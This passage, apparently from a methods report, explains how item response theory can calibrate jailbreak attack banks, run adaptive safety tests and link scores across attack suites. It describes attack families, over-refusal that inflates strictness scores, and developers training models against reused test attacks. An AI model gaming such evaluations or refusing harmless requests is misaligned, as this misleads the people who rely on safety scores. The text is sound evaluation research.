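The constant A scales the peak to 1, and the model does well only when θ falls between the limits. If θ is caution, a clearly harmful request has only a lower limit, and the equation reduces to the 2PL. A harmless request has only an upper limit, and a borderline request has both. The researchers tested the equation on four other tendencies, including risk aversion, so applying it to refusals is still a proposal.

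### Robustness and inability

A weak model may seem safe only because it can't follow an attack, or because it understands the request but can't carry it out. Wang, Han and colleagues found an example of a score that doesn't separate inability from refusal. The benchmark AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes, and its main score ignores whether the agent refused. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of 18 models on a test of scientific knowledge, had the best safety score, 0.89. It may have refused often, or it may have tried and failed. Weakness doesn't guarantee a good score, since Mistral-Nemo did even worse on the knowledge test and scored only 0.35 for safety.

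Zhang and colleagues checked for incomprehension in the Grok models, the only family that showed signs of it. About 2% of the audited responses in low-resource languages showed incomprehension, and removing them changed the attack success rates by less than one percentage point. Elaborate disguises may cause more incomprehension than translation does. Testers can check this by putting harmless tasks of similar difficulty into the same disguises. If a model can't complete those tasks, its safe responses to the harmful versions are weak evidence of its willingness to refuse, and a later, more capable version may comply.

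### Alternatives to one number

Multidimensional IRT gives each model several traits. With two, the equation is

P(resist) = σ(a_1θ_1 + a_2θ_2 + k)

where a_1 and a_2 measure how strongly the attack depends on each trait, and k sets how easy it is to resist. In the earlier example, fictional attacks would have a_2 = 0 and translated ones a_1 = 0, and A and B would keep the same pair of scores in both suites. But the equation needs many more parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated up to 25,000 from 134 models, and preferred their separate benchmark scores partly because those were more stable. The traits also have no natural axes, since rotating them leaves every prediction unchanged. As *Searching for "Harmful Refusal* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, points out, better predictions from extra dimensions don't establish what those dimensions are.

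A profile is simpler and reports a separate score for each kind of attack or harm. It can reveal weaknesses that an average hides. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), six models gave safe responses more than 83% of the time overall, but none of them did so even half the time on privacy and impersonation. Each score in a profile is less precise, however, because it rests on fewer items. Profiles from different suites are comparable only if their categories match, so *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a standard set of tendencies to measure.

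Averaging the benchmarks into a single score requires deciding which direction counts as better. Scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard have a mean correlation of −0.18. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raises the mean correlation to 0.78, but the average then measures strictness, and a model can improve it by refusing harmless requests.

Helm and colleagues avoid naming traits altogether and place each model near others that behave like it:

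1. Send the same prompts to every model.
2. Use an embedding model to turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. Measure how far apart each pair of models is across all the prompts.
4. Draw a map, with eight dimensions by default, that preserves these distances as well as possible.
5. Predict a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of models close to it.

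They tested this on 79 models and 2,622 prompts, using 50 models to make predictions about the other 29. With five prompts per new model, a Rasch model's predictions were off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Combining it with the map and the raw success rate on those prompts reduced the error to 10.8 points. With ten or more prompts, the Rasch model predicted better than the map alone. Harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, so the map seems to capture a model's general style of responding, which happens to predict its robustness.

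A model's position on this map predicts the success rate of the attack suite already run on neighbouring models. The position isn't tied to a measure of attack difficulty, so when the attacks change, testers have to run the new ones on at least some of those neighbours before the map can predict their success rates.

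## Comparing models that faced different attacks

Once a tester has calibrated a set of attacks, they can measure a new model with only some of them. The calibrated set is an item bank, in which every attack has a known difficulty b and, in the 2PL, a known discrimination a. The tester runs the chosen attacks on the new model, holds their parameters fixed and finds the θ that best explains the responses.

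This allows a comparison of the models in the earlier example, where model A faced only strong attacks and model B only weak ones. Suppose the bank holds 50 attacks at each of the four difficulties. A faces the 100 attacks with b = 1 or 2 and resists 38, while B faces the 100 with b = −2 or −1 and resists 81. Under the Rasch model, the best-fitting values of θ are 0.98 for A and 0.03 for B. A's estimate is therefore 0.95 logits higher, with a standard error of about 0.33 on the difference, even though attacks succeeded against A more than three times as often as against B.

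That standard error treats the difficulties as exact. Because A and B had no attacks in common, the comparison depends on the bank's estimate of how much stronger A's attacks are than B's. If the calibration overestimated that difference by half a logit, A's lead would be half a logit too large, and running more of the same attacks wouldn't reveal the error.

*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) gives security testing as a reason to use IRT. Evaluators often adjust their attacks to the model, so the average attack success rate depends on both the model's weakness and the strength of the attacks. An item bank solves this problem when evaluators choose among saved prompts, but it doesn't help with prompts they write during the test, because nobody has calibrated those.

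### Choosing the next attack

Computerized adaptive testing uses the bank to choose attacks for each model as the test goes on:

1. Start with a provisional θ, usually the panel's average of 0.
2. Calculate how much information each unused attack would give at that θ, using a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of resisting.
3. Run the attack with the most information and record whether the model resists.
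4. Update θ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

Suppose a bank has only three attacks. The table shows their information at the start and after each possible result on the first attack chosen.

| Attack | a | b | At the start (θ = 0) | After resisting the strong attack (θ = 1.00) | After failing it (θ = −0.17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.5 | −1 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
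| Medium | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Strong | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | used | used |

The medium attack matches the starting θ, but the strong attack goes first because its discrimination is twice as high. Each update uses the MAP estimate of θ with a normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Resisting the strong attack raises the estimate by 1 logit, whereas failing lowers it by only 0.17, because an average model had an 88% chance of failing. The tester then runs the medium attack on a model that resisted and the weak attack on one that failed. If a model resists the strong attack but fails the medium one, its estimated θ is 0.66 with a standard error of 0.69, which is so large that a real test needs many more than two attacks.

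Choosing attacks in this way doesn't make the scores unfair if the equation holds. A model's chance of resisting depends on θ, a and b, not on why the tester chose the attack. But an adaptive test makes the attack success rate useless, because robust and fragile models will both fail roughly half the time if the bank has suitable attacks for every model.

### From classifiers to leaderboards

Researchers have applied IRT to machine learning for about a decade. In 2016 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues examined what it could contribute to the field, and Lalor and colleagues used it to build an evaluation scale for language processing. In 2021 Rodriguez and colleagues applied it to leaderboards and, according to Spagliardi and colleagues, found that fewer than 10% of the items determined most of the ranking.

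Later projects used IRT mainly to save money. In 2024, Maia Polo and colleagues released tinyBenchmarks, which cuts a benchmark to about 100 items by grouping items with similar IRT parameters and keeping one from each group. A new model answers only those items. tinyBenchmarks estimates the model's ability from its answers, then uses the fitted IRT equation to calculate its chance of success on each remaining item. The predicted score combines the real answers with these probabilities.

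In metabench (2025), Kipnis and colleagues instead divided the range of abilities into bands and kept the most informative item for each band, which left an average of 143 items per benchmark. Both projects produce one fixed short test for all models.

Calibrating a new item normally requires responses from many models. Truong and colleagues instead trained a program to predict an item's difficulty from its text. This method, which they call amortized calibration, performed about as well as ordinary calibration. In their study of 22 datasets and 172 models, IRT cut the number of queries by about half on average and by up to 86%. They also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. They have published the calibrated difficulties for all 22 datasets and added adaptive testing to HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, so a public item bank of this kind already exists.

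Predicted difficulties would be valuable for jailbreaks because new attacks appear constantly. They would also be riskier, because small changes in training can alter which attacks work on a model, and the text of an attack contains no information about those changes.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, separated the benefits of IRT scoring from those of adaptive selection. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models, then tested 61 to 94 training checkpoints from each of six other models. To check validity, they used each result to predict a model's rank on a different benchmark of the same ability and measured the prediction error. They also measured how much scores jumped between successive checkpoints. Lower is better on both measures.

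| Measure | Random items, accuracy | Random items, IRT score | Adaptive items, IRT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error, 10 items | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank error, 500 items | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation, 10 items | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Variation, 500 items | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With few items, IRT scoring accounts for more than half of the improvement in predicted rank. With 500 items, predicted rank can barely improve further, but adaptive selection still halves the variation. Adaptive selection also avoided mislabeled questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. On one knowledge benchmark, a test of 100 random items contained 0.75 mislabeled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive test.

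*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a larger system of the same kind, calibrated with more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks. It uses the three-parameter equation and stops when the standard error falls below a chosen threshold, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. After a fixed first item, it picks each item at random from the five most informative, so that tests don't keep repeating the same ones. Item exposure, a measure of how often tests reuse items, stayed below 12% on every benchmark. A jailbreak bank would need a similar precaution, since developers could train their models against attacks that appear in every test.

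ATLAS needed 30 to 89 items per benchmark. On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, 41 of the 5,600 items gave an average error in θ of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. That is still about twice the average error of 0.08 implied by the run's threshold, a standard error of 0.1. Some of the gap may come from models that reached the item limit before the threshold, and the rest may come from errors in the item parameters.

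The advantage was also smaller when Li and colleagues converted θ back into ordinary accuracy. ATLAS's estimates were off by 2.0 percentage points on HellaSwag and 2.3 on TruthfulQA, compared with 2.4 and 2.1 for estimates from 100 random items. ATLAS had similar error with about half as many items, which is a useful reduction but smaller than the 90% reduction relative to the full benchmark.

### Short tests of safety

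Spagliardi and colleagues applied the Fluid Benchmarking method to six safety benchmarks. For each one, they held out ten models, calibrated the items on the remaining models, and measured how closely the ranking of the ten by adaptive score matched their ranking by safe-response rate on the full benchmark. They averaged the results over 70 to 100 random splits and looked for the shortest test with a rank correlation of at least 0.90.

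| Benchmark | Full length | Adaptive items | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The savings of 80% to 99.9% that Spagliardi and colleagues report come from the first four rows. On HarmBench, random items did just as well as the adaptive test. On SafetyBench, about 556 random items were enough to reach a correlation of 0.90, which the adaptive test hadn't reached after 3,000 items.

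The SafetyBench failure seems more likely to have come from item selection than from IRT scoring, because random items scored with IRT also reached 0.97. The split left only 19 models for calibration, so many items that seemed to discriminate sharply may have done so by chance. A fixed test that drew evenly on easy and hard items reached 0.91.

A correlation of 0.90 also allows substantial ranking errors. If one of ten models were three places out of position and two other pairs of neighbors were swapped, the correlation would still be 0.903. That may be good enough for monitoring a model during training, but not for claiming that one of two similar models is safer.

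Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed subsets, which are the same for every model and require no calculation during the test. Their best general method repeatedly adds the item that most reduces the calibration models' standard errors. It saved 80% to 92% on three of the benchmarks and 99.8% on AIR-Bench. They recommend calibration for benchmarks that testers will reuse often, but consider it hard to justify for a single evaluation.

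Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a stronger random-sampling baseline. They drew random items from each benchmark in the same proportions as the selected ones and used the same regression to predict full scores from each set. They did this for 20 splits, calibrating on 75% of their models and testing on the other 25%.

The three fixed tests, one for each factor described earlier, have 25 items each. The test of refusal strictness predicted full scores with an error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items. For truthfulness, the errors were 0.041 and 0.048. For contextual harm, they were 0.065 and 0.067, so selecting items made almost no difference.

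Adaptive tests helped most when they were very short. With ten items, their error was 18% to 34% lower than with randomly chosen items on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. With 25 items, the advantage was 4% to 21%. With 50, random items did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. For a combined score across all eight, 25 adaptive items were about as good as 55 random ones, and the two methods were practically equal beyond 100 items.

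These catch-up points give a more realistic idea of the savings. Ten adaptive items are 97% to 99% fewer than a full benchmark contains, but few testers on a tight budget would run the full benchmark. For the combined score, the realistic alternative is 55 random items, and an adaptive test needs a little under half as many.

A calibrated bank can also be used to check how plausible a model's pattern of responses is, given its estimated θ. This check, called person fit, flags a model that resists strong attacks but fails weak ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested it by instructing models to behave more cautiously on selected HarmBench items. It caught 80% to 100% of these runs and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. The check could also show that θ is a poor summary of a particular model. But it works badly with adaptive tests, because the model has a roughly even chance of resisting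 most of the attacks, so hardly any pattern is implausible. To make the check more useful there, a tester could add some very weak and very strong attacks to each adaptive test.

### What a short test shows about a new suite

Adaptive tests provide evidence that models can receive comparable scores after answering different items. Each model in these studies answered its own selection of items, and the resulting rankings mostly agreed with those from the full benchmark. But all the items came from one benchmark, with the same judge and usually a similar style of prompt. One panel of models had also answered the items during calibration, so the items were easy to place on one scale. Li and colleagues calibrated the ATLAS items in separate batches, but they could align the batches because every model had answered every item.

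A new jailbreak suite could differ in all of these respects. It might use other attack methods, which could depend on traits that the old suite barely measured. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that their own short tests can match the full benchmark's scores even if those scores are a poor guide to how safely a model behaves in real use, and that the items may stop separating models as new models appear. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters are specific to the models used for calibration and shouldn't be treated as intrinsic properties of the items. If they are right, a bank calibrated on one set of models can give misleading scores for a very different set.

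The best evidence on whether IRT scores hold beyond a single benchmark comes from tests of capability. It includes the rank predictions by Hofmann and colleagues and a study by Li and colleagues, which compared model rankings on pairs of related benchmarks. Between two sets of school-level mathematics questions, the rank correlation was 0.74 for IRT scores and 0.50 for accuracy. Between college and high-school chemistry, it was 0.90 for IRT scores and 0.44 for accuracy. IRT rankings thus carried over much better than accuracy rankings, but 0.74 is far too low to treat the two mathematics tests as interchangeable.

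Li and colleagues also tested ATLAS on models that were not used to calibrate it. When they left all 321 models of the Mixtral family out of the calibration, the average error in θ on a science benchmark rose only from 0.084 to 0.091. For models released after the calibration models, the error rose to 0.126. These results are encouraging, although knowledge of science may carry over between models better than resistance to particular jailbreaks does.

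Researchers could test directly, and fairly simply, whether jailbreak scores from different attacks are comparable. They could calibrate a large item bank and split it by attack method, with translations and rewordings in one suite and fictional scenarios in the other. They would then estimate each held-out model's θ separately from each suite. If the two estimates differed by more than their standard errors allow, scores from the two suites would not be interchangeable. Neither safety study reports such a test.

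### Whether simpler methods do as well

Critics of these short tests argue that IRT and careful selection add little. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method predicted a new model's accuracy on the whole benchmark from its results on only 50 items. One of the simplest was ridge regression on randomly chosen items, which fits a weight for each item using older models' results and penalizes large weights. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

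| Method | New models similar to the old ones | New models better than the old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Ridge regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| IRT (tinyBenchmarks, basic version) | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| IRT (tinyBenchmarks, combined version) | 3.3 | 4.7 |

In the first column, regression on random items beats both IRT methods, so the elaborate selection seems unnecessary. For the second column, the researchers trained every method on the weaker half of the models and tested it on the top 30%. Regression then had about three times the error of a plain average, while the IRT methods came close to the average but didn't beat it. The only method that beat it, with an error of 4.0, starts from the random average and corrects it using predictions based on other models' results.

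The second column matters more for jailbreak testing, because testers most need scores for new models that may be more robust than any in the panel. For such models, the column gives little reason to prefer regression, but also little reason to think that IRT improves on random sampling. Hofmann and colleagues explain that in any bank, items that every calibration model fails all get the same maximum difficulty, so the bank can't separate models that are good enough to pass some of them. They recommend regular recalibration.

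Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also conclude that plain random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many items, but their averages don't support this for similar models. Random sampling with 100 items had an average error of 3.3 points, the same as the better IRT method with 50 items and worse than regression with 50. When every method used 200 items, the basic IRT method had the smallest error, 1.3 points.

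*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) improves the regression in two ways. The method chooses items that carry a lot of information about the total score but little about one another, and the regression uses pairs of items as well as single ones. With 30 or 50 calibration models, this predicted scores and rankings better than tinyBenchmarks and metabench on benchmarks whose items are scored right or wrong. It also generally remained the best method when whole model families were held out. With very few calibration models, tinyBenchmarks had lower errors. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their short tests on models far better or worse than the calibration models, and they treat adaptive testing as a separate problem.

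Madaan and colleagues had earlier criticized IRT methods for making scores noisier. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for fixed short tests. With 100 items, the variation was 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks, 19.8 for random items and 6.1 for their own adaptive test, so they blame the fixed selection and not IRT itself. This answers Madaan and colleagues well, but it only partly answers the advocates of regression, because Hofmann and colleagues didn't include ridge regression in their comparison. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did apply a regression to their random items, but it used only the total score and the estimated θ, not a weight for each item.

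Regression, like IRT, can put models that faced different attacks on one scale if the panel has faced every attack. A tester can fit one regression that predicts the full suite's success rate from the attacks model A faced, and another that predicts it from the attacks model B faced. The two predictions are directly comparable, and a predicted success rate is easier to understand than a logit.

IRT is more convenient when panel models have missed some attacks, because the likelihood leaves out the missing results. It also suits adaptive tests, where each model's set of attacks would otherwise need its own regression. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) reduces the first advantage by predicting scores from a map that places models according to the content of their responses, even when they answered different questions.

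Neither a calibrated bank nor a fitted regression is enough to compare models tested on a new attack suite with models tested on an old one unless the two suites share some attacks or were run on some of the same models.

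## Linking one attack suite to another

Linking puts scores from two tests on one scale. Equating, the strictest form of linking, makes scores from the two tests interchangeable for any purpose. In a report on educational tests, the National Academies reserve "equating" for forms of a single test built to the same blueprint. AI researchers use the term more loosely. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) uses "score equating" for fitting a curve to each of many different benchmarks and placing the results on a shared ability scale, which by the educational definition is only linking. The difference matters when a company runs a new attack suite and reports what its model "would have scored" on the old one, because that treats the two suites as interchangeable.

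### The conditions for equating

*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists six conditions and describes them as aspirations that real tests rarely meet in full. The table applies them to two cases. In the first, a tester draws two suites at random from the same bank of attacks. In the second, a new suite that uses different attack methods replaces an old suite of templates.

| Condition | Two suites from one bank | Old suite and new attack methods |
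|---|---|---|
| Both measure the same construct | Yes | Doubtful |
| Both use the same testing conditions | Yes | Yes, if the judge and settings stay the same |
| Both are equally and highly reliable | Yes, if they are long enough | Unlikely |
| Equity: it makes no difference which suite a model faces | Nearly | No |
| Population invariance: any group of models gives the same conversion | Possibly | Unlikely |
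| Symmetry: converting a score there and back returns the same score | Yes | Yes |

Symmetry is the easiest condition to meet because it depends only on the conversion formula, but regression doesn't meet it. If scores on two suites correlate at 0.8, the best linear prediction for a model one standard deviation above average on the first suite is 0.8 standard deviations above average on the second. Predicting back to the first suite from that score gives 0.64 instead of 1. The regressions in the previous section therefore can't equate two suites, even if they predict success rates well.

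Dorans and colleagues (2014), in *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions*, explain that the total scores of two linked tests must measure the same dimension, which may be complex rather than a single trait. Two suites that each contain 80% fictional and 20% translated attacks could meet this requirement, but a suite with the opposite mix would measure a different blend. IRT methods are stricter because they require each test to measure one trait, or something close to it, as Cook and Eignor (1991) explain in *IRT Equating Methods*.

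Equity comes from the psychometrician Frederic Lord. Wallin and Wiberg (2024), in *Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating*, state it formally. For every value of θ, converted scores from one test must have the same distribution as scores on the other:

P(converted score ≤ x | θ) = P(score on the other test ≤ x | θ)

Two attack suites can have equal averages and still not be interchangeable. Suppose a regulator requires a robustness of at least 0.5, and a company's model has a true θ of 0. One suite has 100 attacks with b = 0, and another has 16 such attacks. Under the Rasch model, the company's model has a 0.6% chance of passing on the long suite and a 23% chance on the short one, so the company would much prefer the short suite even though both are on the same scale.

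Suites of equal length have a similar problem if they differ in difficulty. Strong attacks measure robust models precisely and fragile ones poorly, and weak attacks do the reverse. Cook and Eignor quote Lord's "awkward conclusion" that, strictly speaking, nobody can equate observed scores on tests of different difficulty. Testers usually write a new jailbreak suite because models have become resistant to the old one, so they deliberately make it harder.

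Population invariance is also doubtful. Chang and colleagues found that models with almost equal average robustness can break on different prompts if they come from separate training runs. A conversion based on one developer's models may therefore be wrong for another's.

Two suites drawn from one bank could come close to being equated, but a suite of new attack methods can at best be linked to an old one. IRT doesn't remove this limit. Cook and Eignor write that many practitioners wrongly expect IRT to handle tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability, and that no equating procedure works adequately for such tests.

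### Shared attacks, shared models or both

Examination boards usually link two tests through shared questions, called anchor items. Each group of pupils takes its own test plus the anchors, and the anchor results show how much the groups differ. Cook and Eignor call this the most typical design, but probably the hardest to carry out well. Having the same pupils take both tests would be simpler, but they would get tired, learn from the first test and perhaps do worse on the second. Examiners can estimate the effect of order by reversing it for half the pupils, though Moses notes that this usually takes a special study.

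Language models avoid most of these problems. If every prompt starts a new conversation and the weights stay fixed, a model can't tire or remember the first suite. (A tester would have to reset an agent that keeps a memory between tasks.) This makes it practical to link suites through shared models, as Li and colleagues did with the batches in ATLAS. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) linked 38 capability benchmarks this way. It used 1,324 results for 179 models, less than a fifth of the possible combinations, and kept only models with results on more than three benchmarks.

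A few shared models can be enough to link two attack suites on a Rasch scale. Suppose five models each face 100 well-matched attacks from each suite. Each model's score on each suite has a standard error of 0.2 logits, so the average difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.13. Linking through 20 well-matched anchor attacks and two separate panels of ten models would give a standard error of about 0.20. But if the true difference between the suites varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the standard error with five shared models rises to about 0.26. Adding models would reduce this error, while adding attacks would have little effect.

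Shared models can link two suites even when the suites have no prompts in common. Shared attacks are more useful when the models in the old panel are no longer available. Using both lets the tester check one link against the other. For example, if developers have trained new models against the old attacks, those attacks will look weaker in the new panel, but an archived older model will be as vulnerable to them as before.

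*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends running a few "anchor candidates" on both versions of a benchmark. If their scores shift by roughly the same amount and their ranking stays stable, the maintainers may present the versions as a linked series. Otherwise they should treat the results as separate. A jailbreak tester following this advice should compare the shifts in logits rather than in raw success rates, because the same shift in logits moves a success rate near 50% much further than one near 5%.

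A shared model can link a new attack suite to an old one only while testers can still run it. They can archive open weights, but they depend on the provider for a closed model. Once the provider withdraws it, they can still have a new judge score its old responses, but they can't run new attacks on it. Its old θ remains comparable with later scores only if other models or attacks connect the scales.

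Testers should use several shared models, including some with open weights, and run a new suite on closed models before they become unavailable. Relying entirely on open models is risky if they are much less robust than the models of interest, because an error in the scale's unit distorts scores more the further a model is from the shared models. If the error inflates distances by 10%, a model three logits above the shared models' average scores 0.3 logits too high.

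Without shared attacks or models, testers would have to compare the panels using background information. *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) studies this approach for school exams, using variables such as school type and scores on another test. The approach requires pupils with the same background to have the same distribution of scores on a given test, whichever group they belong to. For language models, testers would have to assume that size, release date and similar facts account for all the differences in robustness between two panels. That is hard to believe, because the order of safety training examples alone can change which prompts work.

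### Moving one scale onto another

Separate 2PL calibrations usually give each panel a mean robustness of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so testers need two constants, A and B, to convert one scale into the other. With an asterisk for values on the old scale, the conversions are

θ* = Aθ + B

b* = Ab + B

a* = a/A

where A is positive. The conversion leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because

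a*(θ* − b*) = (a/A)(Aθ + B − Ab − B) = a(θ − b)

In the Rasch model, A is 1, so the tester only adds B. The floor c in the three-parameter model stays the same because it is a probability.

The mean-sigma method chooses A and B so that the anchor attacks have the same mean and standard deviation of difficulty on both scales:

A = SD(old b)/SD(new b)

B = mean(old b) − A × mean(new b)

Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and −0.9, −0.4 and 0.1 on the new one. The standard deviations are 0.82 and 0.41, so A = 2. The means are 0 and −0.4, so B = 0 − 2 × (−0.4) = 0.8. A model with θ = 0.6 on the new scale gets

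θ* = 2 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.0

on the old one. An attack with a discrimination of 1.6 on the new scale has 0.8 on the old one, and a standard error of 0.15 in θ becomes 0.30. The constants also describe the panels. The new panel's average model has a robustness of 0.8 on the old scale, and its models are twice as spread out as those in the old panel.

If the two suites share models, the tester can use the same formulas with those models' θ values in place of the anchors' b values. Estimating A then requires models that differ clearly in robustness.

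Mean-sigma is easy to calculate but sensitive to errors in b. If the third anchor's difficulty on the new scale were estimated at 0.6 instead of 0.1, A would fall to 1.31 and B to 0.31, and the model's converted score would drop from 2.0 to 1.1. Errors of that size are common with a panel of ten models. Using more anchors helps, and Moses repeats the long-standing advice to use at least 20 items or 20% of the test. The anchors should also resemble the rest of the suite in content and average difficulty.

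When one panel is much smaller than the other, the link is biased, and adding anchors won't remove the bias. Noise makes the estimated difficulties look more spread out than they are, especially in the smaller panel. Suppose the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 logit in both suites. For attacks that about half the models resist, a panel of 192 models would show a spread of about 1.01, and a panel of ten would show about 1.18. If the small panel is the new one, A is 0.85 instead of 1, and the link shrinks every difference in difficulty between new attacks by about 15%.

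### Matching curves instead of difficulties

A large error in b may hardly change an attack's curve where it matters. A model with θ = 1 resists an attack with b = −4 about 99.3% of the time and one with b = −5 about 99.8% of the time. Mean-sigma treats this as a full one-logit disagreement, even though the predictions are almost the same. Characteristic-curve methods compare the predictions. They search for the values of A and B that make each anchor's new curve, once moved to the old scale, match its old curve as closely as possible.

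The Haebara method minimises the squared differences between the curves of individual anchors:

Σ_θ w(θ) Σ_j [P_j,old(θ) − P_j,new(θ)]²

Here j runs over the anchors, θ runs over a grid of robustness values, and w(θ) sets how much each value counts. The Stocking-Lord method first adds up the anchors' curves to get the expected number of attacks resisted, then minimises the squared difference between the totals:

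Σ_θ w(θ) [Σ_j P_j,old(θ) − Σ_j P_j,new(θ)]²

Suppose that at some θ the new calibration makes one anchor 10 percentage points easier to resist and another 10 points harder. Haebara adds 0.01 for each, while Stocking-Lord adds nothing because the differences cancel. Stocking-Lord is therefore a natural choice when only the total matters. Haebara has an advantage for jailbreaks because it counts disagreements that cancel in the total, and these may indicate that particular attacks have changed.

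Both methods take more computation than mean-sigma, but the difference is minor with a few hundred attacks. Weeks (2010) describes *plink*, a free package for the statistical language R that includes both methods, mean-sigma, and mean-mean, which finds A from average discriminations instead of the spread of difficulties.

Squaring gives large disagreements a lot of influence, so a few anchors that have changed can distort the link. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, use a version of Haebara for Duolingo's English test that penalises large disagreements less steeply and gives more weight to anchors with more responses. Before linking, they fit a provisional mean-sigma link and remove the worst-fitting tenth of anchors, repeating this up to five times. The anchors then only have to be stable as a group, not individually.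 Discarding anchors is easier with tens of thousands of items than with 20, and a tester who removes every jailbreak that fits poorly may be left with anchors that no longer represent the suite.

A and B are estimates too, so a converted score should reflect their uncertainty. Jewsbury and colleagues draw 200 plausible sets of item parameters for each new period, then calculate A and B for each set and use them to convert that set. The spread of the converted values then includes the uncertainty in A and B.

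### Fitting both suites together

Concurrent calibration fits one equation to the responses from both suites together, so it doesn't need A and B. Each anchor gets a single a and b, and the anchors or shared models put both suites on the same scale. Ho and colleagues did this with their 38 benchmarks, fixing the scale's zero and unit by giving the commonsense benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

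A concurrent fit uses all the data and estimates each anchor from both panels, which is valuable when panels are small. But it requires the raw responses from both tests, which another laboratory may not share, and each refit can change published scores. It also gives each anchor only one curve, so it averages over any change in the anchor that separate fits would reveal. The tester should let the two panels have different average robustness. Otherwise, with marginal maximum likelihood, the assumption of a common population pulls their robustness estimates together.

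Fixed-parameter calibration keeps the anchors' old values of a and b and estimates these parameters only for the new attacks. The textbook chapter *IRT Equating using mirt* calls this anchored calibration. This puts the new attacks directly on the old scale, and published scores don't change. A tester with shared models can do the same by fixing those models' θ values. But any error in the old values carries over into the new suite, and the fit can't correct an anchor that has changed. The software also has to estimate the new panel's mean and spread. Default values of 0 and 1 will conflict with the fixed anchors whenever the new models are more robust than the old ones.

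It is hard to say which approach is most accurate for jailbreaks. *Obtaining a common scale for item response theory item parameters* (Hanson and Béguin, 2002) compared separate and concurrent calibration in a simulation with 1,000 or 3,000 respondents per test, far more than the number of models in any panel. *Effect of noncompensatory multidimensionality on separate and concurrent estimation* (2001) found that the result of this comparison also depends on whether the data contain more than one trait.

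With enough data, separate calibration and a single joint fit may give nearly the same results. Jewsbury and colleagues calibrated four quarters of data from the Duolingo test separately, linked and combined the results, and compared them with a single fit to all the data. The two sets of item difficulties correlated at 0.998, and the logarithms of the discriminations at 0.991. But each quarter had hundreds of thousands of test takers, so this doesn't show that separate calibration is reliable with ten models.

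For a public attack bank, fixed-parameter calibration seems the most practical routine method, because users need published scores not to change. Maintainers could occasionally run a concurrent fit as a check. If it shifted the models' scores by more than their standard errors, maintainers would need to look for anchors that had changed and perhaps publish a new version of the scale.

### Linking several traits

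If robustness consists of several traits, A becomes a matrix and B a list of numbers with one entry per trait. With two traits, the conversion is

θ*_1 = A_11θ_1 + A_12θ_2 + B_1

θ*_2 = A_21θ_1 + A_22θ_2 + B_2

The matrix must be able to rotate the traits as well as stretch them, because separate multidimensional fits may use different axes. The tester now has to estimate six constants instead of two. Even with no measurement error, that takes at least three shared models, compared with two for a single trait. *plink* includes extensions of the Haebara and Stocking-Lord methods for this purpose. If every attack depends on only one trait, and the tester knows which one, linking each trait separately is simpler.

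The anchors must also cover every trait. Suppose half the attacks in a suite use a fictional framing and half are translated, and a new panel of models is one logit more robust to the fictional framing but no better at resisting translation. If all the anchors use a fictional framing, the new panel will appear one logit more robust overall. Its improvement on the whole suite is only about half a logit, so the link will place every new model about half a logit too high.

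Li, Chen and Li (2018), in *Exploring the Accuracy of MIRT Scale Linking Procedures for Mixed-format Tests*, simulated a similar problem with tests that combined multiple-choice and written questions. The correct constants were A = 1 and B = 0. When the two traits correlated at 0.5 and all the anchors were multiple-choice, a one-trait Stocking-Lord link gave A = 0.95 and B = 0.05. With anchors of both kinds, it gave A = 1.00 and B = 0.01. The error was small, but the simulated groups had the same distribution of both traits. In the jailbreak example, the error is larger because the new panel has improved on only one trait.

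### Reporting a readable score

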